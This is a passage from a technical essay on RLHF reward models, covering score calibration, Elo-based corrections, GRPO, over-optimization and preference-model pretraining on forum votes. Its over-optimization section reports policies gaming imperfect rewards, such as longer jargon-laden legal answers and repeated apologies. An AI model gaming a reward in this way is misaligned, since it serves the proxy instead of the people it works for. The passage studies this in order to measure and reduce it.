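Even when the data contain all three pairs, noise produces many apparent cycles. If three responses have a clear order and each label agrees with it 84% of the time, one label per pair produces a cycle in 13% of cases. If the responses are equally good and labelers choose at random, the labels form a cycle in 25% of cases.

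Repeated labels help tell real cycles from noise, but only if there are enough of them. With ten labels per pair, three equally good responses would appear to form a cycle, with at least 70% of labels agreeing on every pair, about 1% of the time by chance. A researcher who searched 1,000 such triples would find about ten false cycles. With 100 labels per pair, a cycle that strong would almost never appear by chance.

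Pooling annotators' preferences can create a real cycle even if each person is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which one person ranks three responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social-choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. If three people rank three responses independently at random, a majority cycle appears 5.6% of the time, and in a very large group the rate approaches 9%. Shared tastes usually make cycles rarer.

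To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same people all three pairs several times. Nobody has yet done this on a large sample of chatbot responses. Cycles can happen, and pooling annotators' choices can produce them even when every annotator is rational, but nobody has shown that they are common enough to matter much for training.

### The case for keeping one score

A single score loses little when preference cycles are weak. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove this for a version of Nash learning that uses log-odds as the payoff. If the log-odds are exact score differences, the Nash policy is identical to the standard RLHF policy. If they also have a small cyclic part, the Nash policy is approximately the RLHF policy plus a correction proportional to that part. The score here is a response's average log-odds against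 responses from the initial policy.

They also point out that Nash learning is pessimistic by design, because it optimizes the policy against the opponent that would do best against it. A chatbot's users don't choose such an opponent and may just want a good answer. An equilibrium that alternates between three answers doesn't obviously serve them better than a policy that always gives the same one.

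Even a strong cycle does limited damage if the training pairs are balanced. The three responses then get equal scores, and the policy keeps giving them in the proportions it started with. If it started with 80% A and 10% each of B and C, an opponent that always answered C would win 64% of the time, compared with 50% at the equilibrium. But all three responses are about equally good on average, and the scores still correctly rank them above a response that is worse than all of them.

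The strongest argument against relying on a score alone is that a vector is easy to add. HRC keeps the ordinary score and adds a few outputs to the same network, so the responses don't need to be processed again. A developer could train it on existing comparisons and check whether the vector improves predictions on new pairs. If it doesn't, the developer can discard the vector and use the score alone.

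## What do the scores mean when they are used for training or selection?

A developer who keeps the single score can use it to pick the best of several drafts, filter data or train a policy. Each use depends on different properties of the score.

| Use | What has to be right | What can change without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses | The order within each prompt | Anything that preserves that order |
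| Predicting how often people prefer one response | The gaps within each prompt | A constant added to all of a prompt's scores |
| Reinforcement learning | The gaps, relative to the penalty β | A constant added to all of a prompt's scores |
| Keeping responses above a threshold | The level of every score, across prompts | Only a change made to the threshold as well |

### Order and level

Picking the best draft is the least demanding use of the scores, because it depends only on their order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same constant. The model still ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, so it always picks the right one. Doubling or cubing the scores wouldn't change the choice either.

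A threshold requires much more of the scores. Suppose a developer wants to keep only good responses for a fine-tuning set. Regression models like those trained on HelpSteer2 usually give scores between 0 and 4, and a 3 means "mostly helpful", so the developer can keep everything above 3. But Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model gave the RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.654, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better answer to its prompt as the worse one. A filter that kept only positive scores would throw away many good responses.

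Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry models can filter only by relative score, for example by keeping the best of ten responses to each prompt. This is because the free constant can put each prompt's scores at a different level. A developer who wants a threshold can score a reference response to the same prompt and set the threshold on the difference. If the model's probabilities are right, requiring a difference of at least 1.2 keeps responses that at least 77% of people would prefer to the reference.

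### Are the gaps calibrated?

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make the predicted choice. For example, people should choose the higher-scoring response in 77% of pairs with a score gap of 1.2. To check this, researchers group test pairs by score gap Δ, measure the accuracy in each group, and compare it with the curve 1 / (1 + e^−Δ).

Askell and colleagues tested calibration on held-out summarization comparisons, and every model except the smallest was very well calibrated. Bai and colleagues found the same for preference models trained only on helpfulness. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, which means that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted. A developer can partly correct the underconfidence by multiplying all scores by a number slightly above 1, which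 leaves every ranking unchanged.

These tests used responses similar to the training data. During training, a policy writes responses with higher and higher scores, and preference models are less accurate on high-scoring responses. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Their final preference model was right on 74% of test pairs from their first chat models, 70% of pairs selected by rejection sampling, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

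A calibrated reward model should be right less often about pairs with close scores, and two strong responses usually have similar scores. If the typical gap shrank from 1.05 to 0.71, accuracy would fall from 74% to 67% even with perfect calibration. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that models are less calibrated at high scores, which is how Bai and colleagues describe theirs.

Their comparison with human votes is better evidence. They saved copies of a policy at several points in training, had crowdworkers chat with them, and computed Elo ratings from the crowdworkers' choices. The ratings predicted from the preference model's scores were much too high. A large part of the error arose because the policy in training added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas the models in the crowdworkers' test wrote every turn.

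Bai and colleagues also mention that score gaps may not add up. If A is 2 ahead of B, and B is 2 ahead of C, they would expect A's true lead over C to be less than 4. That is plausible, but the true lead can also be larger than the sum, as it was in the pooled data for the three beach summaries.

### Correcting scores with Elo ratings

Some reward model errors favor responses from particular chat models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) used five open reward models to score many chat models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The average scores agreed well with the chat models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, but a few chat models scored far too high for their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model fine-tuned on preferences. The other overrated models had also gone through preference training, so they may have learned traits that reward models score more highly than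 people do.

The correction has four steps. The overrated model and a reference model, GPT-4o mini, first answer the same 20,000 prompts. The Elo formula then converts the difference between their Arena ratings into an expected win rate. Next, Zhu and colleagues find the offset δ that makes the reward model's average prediction match that rate:

(1/N) Σ σ(s_O + δ − s_R) = P_Elo(O beats R)

Here s_O and s_R are the scores of the overrated model's response and the reference model's response. Finally, they label the response with the higher corrected score in each pair as the better one and train the reward model on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.

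Suppose the overrated model is 100 Elo points behind the reference, so it should win 36% of the time, but the reward model predicts 80%. If the score gap were the same for every prompt, it would be 1.39, and the offset would be −1.96. Real gaps vary, so the offset reverses only the labels of pairs where the overrated model leads by less than 1.96. The offset doesn't cancel as the free constant does, because it applies to only one side of each pair.

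The reward model with the largest error, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench overall and from 68.7% to 73.9% on its chat questions. Training on the same pairs without the offset gave 70.0% overall, so nearly all of the overall gain came from correcting the labels. Averaged over all five reward models, though, the corrected labels added only about 0.6 points compared with the uncorrected ones. The model with the smallest initial error fell slightly, from 66.3% to 66.0%.

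Zhu and colleagues also used the corrected Skywork model to label training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on the most lenient measure of IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 72.1% to 74.5%. It rose to 72.3% when the original reward model supplied the labels.

They argue that the method makes reward models less sensitive to style, but I'm less sure. On RM-Bench's hard setting, in which the worse response has the fancier formatting, three of the five models scored lower after the correction. The offset also changed the training labels, perhaps too much. Before it, 357 chosen and 150 rejected responses contained emojis. Afterwards, 193 chosen and 313 rejected ones did. Elo ratings contain no information about emojis, so the correction may have replaced a bias toward emojis with a bias against them.

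A single offset also assumes that the reward model overrates every response from one source by the same amount. When Zhu and colleagues divided the prompts into six categories, the error was nearly three times as large for factual questions as for mathematics and reasoning. Using a separate offset for each category raised the Skywork model's score from 71.4% to 72.3%.

### The score and the penalty

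Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps directly. The ideal policy from the DPO derivation, with β as the strength of the penalty, is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes Z(x):

π(y_1 | x) / π(y_2 | x) = [π_ref(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_2 | x)] × e^((r_1 − r_2)/β)

Only the difference between the scores appears here, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect. The difference is divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. You can therefore infer little about how strong the penalty is from a β value such as 0.1 unless you also know how far apart the scores are.

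Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write either of two beach summaries, with scores of 1.5 and 0.3. If the scores are log-odds, then after ideal training at β = 1 it writes the first 77% of the time, which is also how often people would choose it over the second. At β = 0.1, it almost never writes the second.

Bai and colleagues used a β of only 0.001. The KL divergence between their trained and initial policies was typically below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they say it might have been unnecessary. With β this low, the formula describes a policy that nearly always writes the highest-scoring response it can find. Training stopped long before the policy reached that point, so the length of training and the learning rate limited the policy much more than the penalty did.

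### Rescaling rewards during training

The constant cancels in the ideal policy, but it can still make training noisy. If one prompt's responses score around −15 and another's around 2, the raw reward depends mostly on the prompt. Training programs therefore subtract an estimate of the usual reward for that prompt, called a baseline.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways to set the baseline, using their best Bradley-Terry model as the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline has the policy write four responses and subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, so any constant shared by all four cancels exactly. The policy started at 55.7% on Arena Hard and reached 58.6% with PPO and 85.0% with REINFORCE. Wang and colleagues suspect that the baseline explains the difference, but REINFORCE also used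 four times as many responses per training step. The reward model worked well for training even though its scores went as low as −33.50.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes a step further. It subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

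The policy trains on the advantage, A_i, instead of the score. Doubling all scores now has no effect on training, whereas before it was the same as halving β.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, which discards the size of the gaps between them. Four responses with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do four responses with scores of 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Yet the reward model predicts that 99.8% of people prefer the best response to the worst in the first group, and only 51.5% in the second. Because GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, it amplifies noise on prompts where the responses are about equally good. Some later versions leave out the division for this reason.

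Developers can also change the shape of the reward. Bai and colleagues saw "no good reason" to use the raw score and suggested penalizing bad responses more heavily. A log-sigmoid transform does this:

r′ = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, r′ is the log probability that people prefer the new response to the reference.

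| Lead over the reference | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.002 |

Raising a bad response's score from −3 to 0 increases the transformed reward by 2.36, but raising a good one's from 3 to 6 increases it by only 0.05. The transform also limits how much the policy can gain from an extremely high score. At β = 0.1, ideal training can multiply a response's odds against one as good as the reference by at most 2^10, or 1,024, whereas with raw scores there is no limit.

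The transform also helps when combining two scores. Suppose one response scores 6 above the reference on helpfulness but 3 below it on harmlessness, and a second scores 1 above it on both. The raw sums are 3 and 2, which favor the first response, but the transformed sums are −3.05 and −0.63, which favor the second. However, the choice of reference now matters. If r_ref is too low, nearly every response gets a reward close to zero and the policy has little to learn from. Picking the best of N by a single score is unaffected, because the transform keeps the order.

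### Over-optimization

A policy trained too hard on an imperfect score can get better scores and worse responses at the same time. Researchers call this over-optimization, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A policy can write three responses, A, B and C, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that C has in abundance. If the feature's values are 0.1, 0 and 1 (invented figures), the rewards are 0.58, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the ideal policy then gives:

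| | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 84% | 9% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| β = 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The reward model ranks the policy's early responses well, because it scores A above B and C hardly ever appears. Mild training therefore helps, but strong training makes the policy produce C, the rare response that the reward model gets wrong, more often. Multiplying the scores by ten with β at 0.1 would have done the same damage.

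Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern. A "gold" reward model stood in for people, and they trained policies against other reward models, called proxies. They then related the gold score to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

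and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and then falls. It is back at its starting level when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak.

Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably raise its gold score. In their setup, the penalty was therefore little better than stopping early. Larger policies gained less from training but over-optimized by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

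The 2022 work has held up fairly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a new law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It worked for both best-of-N selection and a policy adjusted by the reward. Both studies are limited by using a gold reward model in place of people, because a proxy trained on its labels may fail in different ways from one trained on human choices.

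The curve doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that also describes steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The shape depends on whether the reward model's errors favor the responses that training makes more common.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning experiment in which quality fell almost from the start of a GRPO run. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

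The exploited feature can be quite ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed. Bai and colleagues report that early in their project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

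To detect over-optimization without new human labels, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and scored its responses with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. This test can miss errors that both models share, such as a bias from the crowdworkers who labeled both halves.

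The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues tested this with two datasets of equal size. One held about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their first models, and the other was an even mixture of such comparisons, rejection-sampling data and data from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

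### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow if the policy's own responses all get similar scores, however accurate the reward model is. They call the spread of those scores the reward variance.

The reason is in the gradient. For a simple policy that assigns each response a probability through a softmax, the push on response i is

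π_i × (r_i − average reward)

Suppose three responses are equally likely under the policy, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C. An accurate reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. A less accurate one scores them 2, 0 and 0.5, which puts C ahead of B. The upward push on A is 0.003 with the first model and 0.39 with the second, so training with the less accurate model raises the probability of A more than a hundred times as fast.

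A developer could fix this case by multiplying the first model's scores by 100, or by using GRPO, which rescales scores automatically. But rescaling doesn't help when the policy rarely writes the responses that the reward model clearly separates from the rest. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2, B 0.01 and C 0. If a policy writes A 30% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C, the push on A is 0.42. If it writes A only 0.1% of the time, the push is 0.002. Most groups of responses then contain only B and C, and GRPO would enlarge the 0.01 difference between their scores.

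This is why a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, as Razin and colleagues also show. A public benchmark can't show this, because it gives each reward model a single rank regardless of which language model it is used with.

Accuracy still matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced their best reward model with Nvidia's older regression model, which is less accurate on RewardBench, the policy trained with PPO scored 49.3% on Arena Hard instead of 58.6%, lower than its score before training. The two reward models also differ in other ways, so this example doesn't establish a general rule. Before choosing between reward models of similar accuracy, a developer can have the policy write several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and check how widely each reward model spreads their scores.

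## Does training first on Stack Exchange and Reddit votes save human comparisons?

Human comparisons are expensive, while forum users have made millions of similar judgments for free. Askell and colleagues proposed training on these judgments between language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons, a stage they called preference model pretraining (PMP). In this stage, a network with a scalar head learns to predict which of two texts people thought better, using public votes and edits. Fine-tuning then starts from that network instead of a plain language model. PMP made large reward models more accurate when they were fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, but its advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew.

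### How votes become pairs

The data came from three public sources:

| Source | Text that should score higher | Text that should score lower | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | The answer with the better vote score | Another answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | A comment with fewer | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A section without vandalism | The same section with vandalism that editors later reverted | 1.4 million |

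Together that is 8.3 million pairs, about 130 times as many as the human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues released for summarization.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Visitors vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues turned this into a score for each answer:

score = round(log₂(1 + upvotes)), plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

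An answer with a negative vote total gets a score of −1.

Suppose someone asks how to get sand out of a bicycle chain after a trip to the beach, and three people reply (invented figures):

| Answer | Votes | Accepted | log₂(1 + votes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a detailed guide to cleaning the chain | 100 | No | 6.66 | 7 |
| B, two sentences recommending a degreaser | 12 | Yes | 3.70 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
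| C, "buy a new bike" | −3 | No | none | −1 |

This gives three possible pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the order within each pair, so A's lead of 2 over B counts the same as its lead of 8 over C.

The logarithm and the rounding therefore matter mainly because they create ties. Every total from 90 to 180 votes gives a score of 7, so a fourth answer with 150 votes would tie with A, and the model would have no ranking to learn from the pair. This is sensible because a 50-vote difference between two popular answers may reflect little more than which one appeared first. Acceptance by the asker adds one point, about the same as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 50 votes would also tie with A.

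Votes are still a rough measure of quality. A good answer posted a week late may get few votes because most readers have left, and a Reddit comment can get many because it is funny. The Wikipedia pairs have cleaner labels, but a model learns something narrower from them because the vandalism that editors revert is obviously bad. None of the three sources contains human comparisons of chatbot replies, so their value depends on how well the training transfers to other tasks.

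### Seven tasks at seven model sizes

Askell and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with and without the extra stage on the same small datasets. They had seven language models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They averaged the accuracy over seven tasks:

- **Learn to Summarize:** the human comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues.
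- **HellaSwag:** a test in which the model has to pick the right ending for a short description of an everyday situation.
- **Ethics:** five sets of questions on commonsense morality, justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. In the last set, for example, the model has to tell which of two scenarios is more pleasant.

Askell and colleagues compared the models after 500 fine-tuning pairs and again after 5,000. With all three sources combined, the extra training stage raised average accuracy at both points. The gain was clearest for the three models above about one billion parameters (2.7, 13 and 52 billion), but the smaller models also showed positive results.

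Askell and colleagues also ran the stage on each source separately for the 52-billion-parameter model. Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia each improved average accuracy on their own, as did the mixture. In all four cases, the gain shrank as the number of fine-tuning pairs grew. They report that the stage often improved accuracy even after the model had seen all the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining on Wikipedia vandalism alone helped, even though spotting vandalism has little to do with choosing the better of two decent summaries. Part of the benefit may come from learning the format of the task. A new scalar head starts with random weights, and the network beneath it has not been trained to condense a whole text into one score at the last token. With 500 pairs, a plain language model has to learn both this format and the preferences, while a model that has been through PMP has already learned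 the format. Pretraining on an arbitrary property, such as which of two texts has more commas, would show how much of the gain comes from the format alone.

Only one of the seven tasks, summarization, has people choosing between two responses to the same prompt, so only that task directly measures whether PMP saves human comparisons of the usual kind. HellaSwag has a correct answer for each question, and the ethics tasks test judgments about scenarios. The seven-task average therefore shows that PMP saves labeled examples on a mixture of tasks.

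A formula from Bai and colleagues gives a rough idea of what an accuracy gain is worth in labels. For preference models trained on their helpfulness data, accuracy followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 ln(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons, taking the logarithms as natural ones. Doubling D adds about one percentage point. At that rate, an improvement of two points is worth nearly four times as many comparisons, because e^(0.02/0.015) is 3.8. The exchange rate is probably less generous with only a few hundred comparisons, since each new one then tends to raise accuracy more. But it explains why developers care about gains that look small. With 20,000 comparisons, a two-point gain would save the cost of collecting more than 50,000 others.

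### Labels in place of rankings

The best version of the stage did not rank one person's text against another's. Askell and colleagues instead "binarized" the data. Suppose A is the better answer in a pair and B the worse one. They put the label GOOD or BAD in front of each text and made two new pairs:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A".
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

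Each comparison is now between two copies of the same text with different labels, and the copy with the right label should win. The loss for the original pair becomes

L = −log σ[r(GOOD: A) − r(BAD: A)] − log σ[r(BAD: B) − r(GOOD: B)]

To see what this trains, write s(X) for r(GOOD: X) − r(BAD: X), the amount by which the GOOD label raises the score of a text X. The loss is then

L = −log σ(s(A)) − log σ(−s(B))

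This is the loss of the win-or-lose classifier that Sun and colleagues later proposed as an alternative to Bradley-Terry training.

In the bicycle example, answer A wins both of its pairs and answer C loses both, so training raises s(A) and lowers s(C). Answer B beats C but loses to A, so one pair pushes s(B) up and the other pushes it down. With no other influence, s(B) would settle at zero. The ranked version would learn directly that B belongs between A and C.

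Binarizing also leaves more of the scores undetermined. No term in the loss compares "GOOD: A" with "GOOD: B", so adding 100 to the scores of both labeled versions of A, but not of B, doesn't change the loss. Binarized pairs leave one constant free for each text, rather than one for each prompt as ordinary comparisons do, so they don't determine which of two different texts should score higher under the same label.

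For the pretraining stage, binarized pairs worked better than ranked ones. Average accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points higher after fine-tuning on 5,000. This seems surprising because Askell and colleagues had found preference learning most useful for tasks with a ranking from worse to better.

### Why a learned ranking can get in the way

Askell and colleagues suggest that a network trained on ranked pairs learns the forum's ranking, then has to unlearn it where the new task's ranking differs. Suppose forum voters like long answers with jokes, while the people comparing summaries want short, plain ones. After ranked pretraining, the network would score a long, jokey summary well above a plain one. Fine-tuning would have to close that gap before the plain summary could score higher.

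The gradient weights from the Bradley-Terry loss give an idea of the cost. Say the better summary should end up ahead by 1.2, and each small update moves the gap Δ in proportion to its gradient weight, σ(−Δ). The number of updates needed to move from a starting gap of Δ₀ to 1.2 is then proportional to

(1.2 + e^1.2) − (Δ₀ + e^Δ₀)

A gap that starts at −3 needs 7.5 units of training, about twice the 3.5 needed for one that starts at 0. The large gradient weight on confident mistakes keeps this difference from being larger. But where the forum and the new task agree, ranked pretraining gives the network a head start. Whether it helps overall depends on how often they agree and how confident the network has become about the cases where they don't.

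To test the idea, Askell and colleagues built an artificial task with 676 symbols. The network learned about the symbols in pretraining and then had to learn a scrambled order in fine-tuning. The two orders were unrelated, so what it had learned about which symbol ranks higher was useless, and about half of it was wrong. Binarized pretraining again transferred better than ranked pretraining, as expected from the explanation.

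The symbol test shows that unlearning can be a real problem, but it's an extreme case. Forum votes and human comparisons of summaries surely agree more often than two random orders do, since people dislike incoherent text in both settings. So we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 5-point gap on real tasks comes from unlearning. The gap could also have other causes. For example, binarizing turns each original pair into two, so the network processes four labeled texts instead of two and may learn more from the same votes.

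One test would be to sort the fine-tuning pairs by whether a model trained only on forum votes already gets them right. If ranked pretraining does worse than binarized pretraining mainly because the model has to unlearn some of what the votes taught it, the gap should appear mostly on the pairs that the forum model gets wrong.

### Keeping the language model intact

Pretraining with the preference loss alone transferred badly. Askell and colleagues fixed this by adding the ordinary language-modeling loss:

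L = L_PM + μ L_LM

L_PM is the preference loss on a pair. L_LM is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next token. The coefficient μ is the weight on L_LM. During this stage the network therefore needs both its old word-prediction layer and the new scalar head, though the finished reward model uses only the scalar head.

Transfer is probably poor because the preference loss puts few constraints on the network. Each pair has one label, which holds at most one bit of information, so all 8.3 million labels hold at most about one megabyte. A network can reduce this loss with a few shortcuts, such as recognizing the tone of a downvoted answer. The loss doesn't directly penalize the network for losing the knowledge of grammar, facts and context that it gained from predicting text, even though the next task may need it. The language-modeling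 loss gives feedback at every token and increases as soon as the network starts to lose this knowledge.

Training on forum data is more likely to damage the network than the later fine-tuning on a few thousand human comparisons, because it makes many more updates and each can move the parameters about ten times as far. Bai and colleagues, whose setup follows the earlier paper, used a learning rate of 10% of the language-model pretraining rate for the forum data and 1% for human comparisons.

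The repair also makes it harder to tell how much the votes help. The combined stage gives a model extra practice at predicting forum answers and encyclopedia text as well as at judging them. To isolate the effect of the votes, you would compare this model with one trained on the same texts for just as long with L_LM alone. Without that comparison, the extra practice at prediction could explain some of the gain on a task such as HellaSwag, which depends heavily on predicting what comes next.

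### Replacing the worse text with a machine's

Making comparisons from forum data requires at least two human texts with different votes. Good human writing without a worse text to compare it with is far more plentiful, so Askell and colleagues tried keeping the better text from each pair and replacing the other with one written by a language model.

This improved transfer to HellaSwag, but not to the utilitarianism task. The HellaSwag result is less encouraging than it looks because the test's wrong endings are also machine-written, so a network that has learned to tell human text from machine text can pick many of the right endings without knowing what makes an ending sensible.

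In the ideal case, such a model learns the score that Pukdee and colleagues later derived for pairs whose winner always comes from one source and whose loser always comes from another:

r(x, y) = ln [p_human(y | x) / p_machine(y | x)] + c(x)

That measures how human a text looks. It matches quality only to the extent that human texts are better than machine texts and differ from them in no other way. A chatbot's reward model is used almost entirely to compare machine-written responses with each other, so the ability to detect machine text is of limited use. The method also becomes less useful as language models improve, because the two probabilities move closer together and the remaining differences may be stylistic.

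### From experiment to standard stage

A few months after the first paper, Bai and colleagues used preference model pretraining (PMP) in a working assistant. All their preference models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, were trained in the same three steps: language-model pretraining, PMP on a mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia pairs, and fine-tuning on crowdworkers' comparisons. They limited PMP texts to 1,024 tokens, and made a single pass over the data in every stage to reduce overfitting. They used the end-of-context token in both PMP and fine-tuning, so the network produced its score in the same place in both stages.

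Training first on forum votes suits a project that collects new comparisons and updates its preference models every week. The votes don't change, so a developer can run this stage once, save the network, and start each new round of fine-tuning from the saved copy.

Because every preference model went through PMP, their results can't show how much it contributed. They also had 118,000 human comparisons on helpfulness (44,000 from the first models, 52,000 from rejection sampling and 22,000 from later policies) and 44,000 on harmlessness. The total is more than 30 times the 5,000 pairs at which Askell and colleagues measured a benefit, and that benefit was already shrinking before 5,000. PMP may have improved the final preference models by a fraction of a point, or by more on the kinds of prompts that crowdworkers rarely wrote.

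One of Bai and colleagues' side experiments hints that training on forum votes may have had a lasting effect. They took answers from Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, and measured how much more probability a policy assigned to popular answers than to unpopular ones. The gap was larger for policies trained with RLHF than for the starting model, a language model fine-tuned on Python code. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained policies are better at telling good answers from bad. But the preference model that rewarded these policies had itself trained on Stack Exchange votes, so the policies could have learned the voters' preferences through the reward. The crowdworkers' choices could equally have produced the effect, since people seeking help probably like many of the same answers as voters do.

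### Results from 2021 and models from 2026

The main reason these results may not apply today is that language models now train on far more text before they see any votes. Askell and colleagues' models had trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and books. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3, nearly 40 times as many. A network trained on that much text, including a great deal of forum discussion, may already distinguish helpful answers from useless ones well enough that votes add little. But the benefit in 2021 was clearest in the larger models, so stronger networks may instead gain more from the votes, and the 2021 experiments are compatible with both possibilities.

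Many developers also no longer start from a plain language model. Wang and colleagues built their reward models on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. Such a model has in effect already been trained on preferences, with data much closer to the final task than Reddit comments are. Training it on forum votes might even do harm if it then has to unlearn them.

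Small datasets are still common, though. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 comparisons, close to the larger of the two dataset sizes in the transfer tests. They got their best results by training on ratings first and comparisons second, so an earlier stage with different labels helped here too.

*CodePMP* (2024) gives newer evidence that the stage itself can still be useful, although it pretrains on pairs of code samples instead of forum votes. On CodeUltraFeedback, a test of code preferences, the extra stage raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 68.4% to 75.8% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 69.1% to 76.2%. The smaller model with the stage was well ahead of the larger one without it. On ReClor and LogiQA, two tests of logical reasoning, reward models that had been through the stage matched or beat others fine-tuned on many more examples. The coding gain is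 less surprising, since the pretraining data and the test are both about code. The reasoning result is closer to what Askell and colleagues claimed, because the skill had to carry over to a different kind of problem.

Askell and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy. They did not train policies on its scores, so their tests can't show whether forum pretraining makes a reward model harder to exploit. Pretraining on millions of varied texts could make the scores more reliable on responses unlike those in the human comparisons, which is where over-optimization usually begins. But voters also reward confidence, humor and length, and a policy strongly optimized for the scores might learn to exploit those features. A direct test would train two policies from the same starting point, one against a reward model with forum pretraining and one against a reward model without it,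 and have people compare their responses at several stages of training.

To test the effect on accuracy alone, a developer could fine-tune one current language model on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 human comparisons, with and without first training it on forum votes. *WorldPM* (2025) comes close to this test, with models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million forum pairs.

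## Do forum votes still help larger and newer reward models?

Forum votes still help, mainly when human comparisons are scarce. In *WorldPM*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on forum votes, then fine-tuned them on ordinary preference data. With about 7,000 pairs for fine-tuning, training on votes first raised the largest model's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, averaged over 18 tests. With 800,000 pairs, the average gain was 0.3 points.

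### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

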